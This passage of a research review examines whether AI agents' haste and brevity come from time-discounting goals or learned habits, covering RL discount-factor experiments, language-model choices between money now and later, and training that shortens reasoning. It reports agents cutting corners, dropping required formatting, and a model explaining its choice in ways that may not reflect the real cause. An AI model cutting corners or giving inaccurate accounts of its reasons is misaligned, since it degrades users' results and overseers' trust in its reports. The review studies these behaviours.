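This advantage doesn't extend to every agent that must give up something substantial. The agent that wants one success will choose A over C once the risk to the project exceeds about 1.9% a year. The agent that wants as many successes as possible from 90 units has more reason to economize. If the same risk threatens its remaining attempts but not the successes it already has, it will keep choosing B until the risk reaches about 6.7% a year.

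## What trained AI systems show about haste and thrift

We know each agent's goal in the worked examples, but we have to infer a trained AI system's goal from what it does, and the same quick answer can have different causes. The system's goal may include time, so that later success is worth less to it. Or training may have left it with a habit of brevity that persists even when speed doesn't help. A system may also state a preference for earlier rewards, as people do in the text it learned from, without acting on that preference when it works.

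Experiments show clearly that training can make systems faster or slower. They are much weaker evidence about the cause.

### Agents trained with different discount factors

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made one of the most direct recent comparisons of training with and without time discounting. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where an agent carries out requests such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. An attempt earns credit for final success and for each automatic check it passes on the way. When the discount factor γ is 1, a turn gets full credit for everything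 the agent achieves from then on, whereas at γ = 0.95 that credit shrinks by 5% for each turn of delay.

Discounting lowered success on 168 test tasks from 71.5% to 68.5% for the 4B model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the 9B model, and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the 35B model. For the two smaller models, Ma and colleagues also give results by difficulty. The last two columns below compare the share of its successes that each model lost with the largest share an agent with γ = 0.95 would give up to save that many turns:

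| Model | Tasks | Turns (γ = 1, then 0.95) | Success (γ = 1, then 0.95) | Successes lost | Most a discounter would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4, 15.5 | 93.3%, 92.6% | 1% | 14% |
| 4B | Medium | 23.9, 20.2 | 73.8%, 69.0% | 7% | 17% |
| 4B | Hard | 33.7, 29.3 | 20.2%, 17.9% | 11% | 20% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4, 14.0 | 95.2%, 88.6% | 7% | 12% |
| 9B | Medium | 21.5, 18.0 | 78.7%, 64.8% | 18% | 16% |
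| 9B | Hard | 31.2, 24.1 | 19.4%, 9.8% | 49% | 31% |

The 4B model gave up fewer successes than the discount would justify. On hard tasks the 9B model gave up far more, losing half its successes to save about seven turns. An agent discounting at γ = 0.95 would have refused that trade, so the result looks more like a habit of making short attempts that spread to tasks it didn't suit. The comparison is rough, because the turn counts include failed attempts, training also rewarded partial progress, and success rates varied a lot between the three training runs. But part of the training signal compared whole attempts without a discount, which should have made the models less hasty than the last column would suggest.

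Another version of the experiment also suggests a habit. Ma and colleagues applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded, so it could only favor some successes over others, usually the quickest. Success on the test tasks still fell to 73.6% for the 9B model and 74.3% for the 35B model, though the 4B model did as well as before. Training the two larger models to prefer some successes over others may therefore have made them less likely to succeed on new tasks.

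Removing the discount doesn't always help. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), Qwen models earned a bonus for gathering useful information before acting, and γ reduced the bonus because information takes at least two steps to pay off. The average number of steps rose with γ in all four test environments:

| Environment | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks described in text | 12.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 |
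| Online shopping | 10.1 | 19.8 | 38.7 |
| Android phone apps | 13.2 | 22.7 | 44.8 |
| Desktop computer tasks | 11.8 | 21.3 | 42.6 |

Success rose with γ at first but fell when γ was too high, because the agents collected redundant information that interfered with their decisions. Unlike an ideal expected-utility maximizer, these models could make worse decisions with more information. The experiment also shows that agents can be wasteful without being hasty, since raising γ from 0.9 to 1 roughly doubled the number of steps for no benefit.

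In other kinds of reinforcement learning, the best discount factor (γ) depends on how the agent is trained. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an agent to move the atoms of a crystal into a stable arrangement. A higher γ worked better when training added a lot of random noise to the agent's actions, and a lower γ worked better when it added little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained an agent to adjust a search algorithm's settings as it ran. A higher γ made it easier to plan over long runs but made learning less stable, so it helped with some reward functions and hurt with another.

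Poor results at a high discount factor (γ) can reflect a failure to learn, so they don't show that patience is a bad policy. A low γ doesn't show that the designers wanted haste either, since they may have lowered it only to stabilize learning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports that lowering γ generally does this even if the intended objective has no discount.

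There is less evidence about risk-taking. The crystal paper states that a small γ encourages an agent to take more risks, but it compares settings by score, length of run and the largest force left on the atoms, rather than by risk taken. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the best choice at a small fork with a hazard. The agent should take the left branch if γ is very small or very large and the right branch if γ is in between, so greater patience needn't move an agent steadily towards one option. *Decoupling Time and Risk* argues that a single discount factor is too restrictive to describe preferences about both time and risk. A brief search found no experiment that trained agents at several discount factors and measured how much risk they took.

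*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers robots that learn from human demonstrations but could finish faster than the demonstrators. In a maze experiment, the paper adds a penalty for each time step to an existing learning method, testing three sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. None made that method as efficient as the paper's own, which rewards progress towards the goal. The paper notes that a uniform penalty treats useful and useless steps alike, and that if failure ends the task, the penalty encourages the robot to fail quickly. Failing quickly would not be evidence of a preference for reaching the goal sooner.

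### Choosing between money now and money later

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how language models discount delayed money by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000, for example, the model gives money at that date half the weight of money now.

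The discount weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. This result describes only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because Mazeika and colleagues left the others out of the main analysis.

One study concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the hyperbolic shape of their discount curve isn't enough to show this. A hyperbolic curve can describe a patient or an impatient agent, depending on the parameter k. If money received after t months is weighted by 1/(1 + kt), $1,000 in five years counts as $625 when k = 0.01 and as $16 when k = 1.

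A preference for $1,000 now can also come from derived discounting, since a person could invest the money and the later payment might never arrive. A model may give the same answer because it has learned how people reason about money. It won't receive either payment, so it gives up nothing whichever it chooses.

Later work suggests that many models don't answer consistently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a smaller sum today or a larger one, of about $25, $55 or $85, after a delay. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the extra money is greater and less often when the delay is longer. Most models showed no such pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. Some researchers have found that people's moods affect their patience. The study also tried steering models towards sadness, but this didn't reliably produce the expected pattern either.

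*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports an exchange that shows why even an orderly answer is hard to interpret. A model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but preferred the 20 cents once the earlier payment fell to 16. If the model discounted at a constant rate, these choices would imply a discount factor between 0.93 and 0.95 per week, making $1,000 a year from now worth between $21 and $60 today. When the researchers asked why it had switched, the model mentioned hyperbolic discounting as a common pattern in people's choices. It may have been reproducing a familiar psychology experiment, although its explanation may not describe what caused the switch.

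Some evidence suggests that models' stated preferences are connected to their other answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. In another test, larger models' ratings of intermediate situations more closely reflected the outcomes those situations were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The models' ratings can therefore reflect how useful a situation is as a means to an end, but both tests compare one set of answers with another.

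*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a way to study a language model's internal activity using forced choices, which the model answers with a single token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can replace part of the model's activity during one question with activity from another and check whether the answer changes. This could identify what produces a stated preference for earlier money. To learn whether the preference affects the model's work, researchers would also have to give it tasks that it could finish sooner by accepting a higher chance of failure.

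The same paper says that fully describing a model's time preferences requires checking whether they are stable across contexts. The search found no experiment that varied the language of the question or asked the model to adopt different personas, but no separate search was done for such studies.

### Training that changes how long models reason

Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, often for thousands of tokens. Developers usually reward only a correct final answer and set the discount factor γ to 1, so a right answer earns the same reward however long it takes. The length of the reasoning can still change a great deal during training.

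Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a preference about time. They set γ = 1 in all their training runs. But for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, they also set a second number, λ, to 0.95. PPO compares the final reward with the reward it predicted and passes the difference, R, back to earlier tokens. Each step back multiplies the difference by λ. Training then averages over all T tokens of the response, so the average signal for a long response is roughly

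R / (T × (1 − λ))

if the predictions change little from one token to the next. The method gives a correct answer a reward of +1 and a wrong one, in the required format, −0.5. If it predicted a reward of about zero, the average signals are:

| Length of response | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.010 | −0.005 |

Training encourages short correct answers more strongly than long ones, and discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. It therefore pushes a model towards shorter answers when it is usually right and longer answers when it is usually wrong. Discounting has a similar effect because it favors earlier rewards and later losses. Fatemi and colleagues note that the discount factor γ would act on the training signal in much the same way as λ. But λ is part of the learning method, and the objective itself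 does not depend on length.

To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on four problems that it never solved. Its responses grew longer as training reduced the penalty signal. They then trained 1.5B and 7B versions on eight problems from a mathematics dataset. The average response length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5B model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7B model.

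Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% and from 71.6% to 72.1%, because a large gain on multiple-choice science questions outweighed losses of about 1 to 3 percentage points on all three mathematics benchmarks. Fatemi and colleagues also chose which stage of training to report partly by how short the responses were. So brevity probably reduced mathematics accuracy slightly, even though training did not penalize time.

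Correct answers also tended to be shorter than wrong ones. On one benchmark, the 1.5B model used an average of 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Hard problems are likely to produce responses that are both long and wrong, so this difference doesn't show that cutting an answer short makes it better.

The training method can reverse the effect. GRPO learns from differences between attempts in the same group, so it learns nothing about the task when every attempt fails. When Fatemi and colleagues used it on four unsolvable problems, the responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The only signal left was a penalty for departing from the original model, and short responses probably incurred less of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a model that answers questions about sound. Under plain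 GRPO, the model's reasoning shrank almost to nothing. It grew without limit when the researchers rewarded good reasoning steps, and stayed stable when they also penalized length.

Some developers do put time into the reward. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ for every token of reasoning. Here are some of their results:

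| Model | Test | Average length without and with discounting | Accuracy without and with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | School mathematics | 218, 170 | 91.1%, 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Competition mathematics | 491, 385 | 64.8%, 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Competition mathematics | 328, 258 | 24.5%, 24.8% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad problems | 1,060, 708 | 36.9%, 35.7% |

They also give a theoretical reason to expect shorter answers without a loss of accuracy. If p is a model's chance of success and L is the average length of its successful attempts, its discounted value for γ near 1 is approximately

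p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, length matters less, until it only breaks ties between equally accurate ways of answering, much as a chess engine picks the quicker of two certain wins. How close γ must be to 1 for this to happen depends on the problem and on what the model can learn.

The accuracy results are less surprising than they look, because Ayoub and colleagues reported the setting that gave the shortest responses while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. When they discounted more steeply in a separate test with a 1.7B model, responses kept getting shorter and accuracy fell. They warn that if a model changes too quickly, it can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. To prevent this, they penalized large departures from a recent version of the model.

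The closest thing to cutting corners in these experiments appeared when Ayoub and colleagues discounted every token instead of only the reasoning. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by between half a percent and one percent, and the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. Dropping a zero barely shortens the answer and makes it wrong, so a model that was weighing length against success would not do it. A learned tendency to write less is a better explanation.

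Other designs try to limit such damage by choosing when to charge for length:

- *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) gives shorter answers a higher reward only if they are correct.
- *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a heavy penalty on easy problems and a light one on hard problems.
- *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) lets the user select the strength of the penalty by asking for a long or short response.
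- *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that trains a model to meet a token target in the prompt.

In the last two designs, a short answer may show only that the model follows instructions. If the same model writes at length when asked, a fixed desire to finish early probably doesn't explain the short answer.

### Tests that would separate a goal from a habit

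Developers often release a new model with a system card, which describes how the model behaved in tests. The search behind these results didn't cover 2026 system cards or independent evaluations, which may contain measurements of agents that stop early, cut corners under time limits or use too many tokens.

Such measurements would need careful interpretation. An agent might stop early because it mistakenly thinks it has finished, because it has almost used up its token budget, or because training rewarded short attempts. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator has to change the reason for hurrying and see whether the agent's behavior changes too, as in Tyler's test for derived discounting.

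Suppose an agent can choose between the two plans used earlier, a 10-step plan that succeeds 80% of the time and a 40-step plan that succeeds 95% of the time. The evaluator tells it these figures and makes several changes to the task:

| Condition | Goal discounts steeply | Agent hurries only for practical reasons | Habit of short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, danger or other work | Fast plan | Reliable plan | Fast plan |
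| A 1% risk at each step that something stops the job | Fast plan | Fast plan | Fast plan |
| No danger, but a long written plan would finish the job sooner | Writes the long plan | Has no reason to write it | Writes a short plan |

The first condition separates practical reasons from the other two explanations. The third separates a goal from a habit, because an agent that values early success should write more if that lets it succeed sooner, while an agent with a habit of brevity would still write less and finish later. None of the experiments above includes the third condition. In nearly all of them, using fewer tokens or turns also meant finishing earlier, so they can't show whether a model had learned to prefer using less or finishing sooner.

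The same test can check whether a model's stated preferences match its behavior. If a model's answers favor $1,000 now over $2,000 next year, but it always chooses the reliable plan when delay is harmless, those answers are a poor guide to how it carries out tasks.

Thrift needs a different test, because none of these experiments gave a model another use for the tokens it saved. An evaluator could give an agent one token budget for ten tasks, some easy and some hard. An agent that economizes for instrumental reasons should save tokens on the easy tasks and use them on the hard ones. If the evaluator then raised the budget beyond what the agent could use, that agent would no longer have a reason to save. An agent that still kept its answers short, even when this made them less accurate, would have either a habit of brevity or a goal that includes thrift. The evaluator could distinguish the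 two by offering a tool that uses few tokens in total but requires a long request. An agent with thrift as a goal would write the request, while one with only a habit of brevity probably wouldn't.
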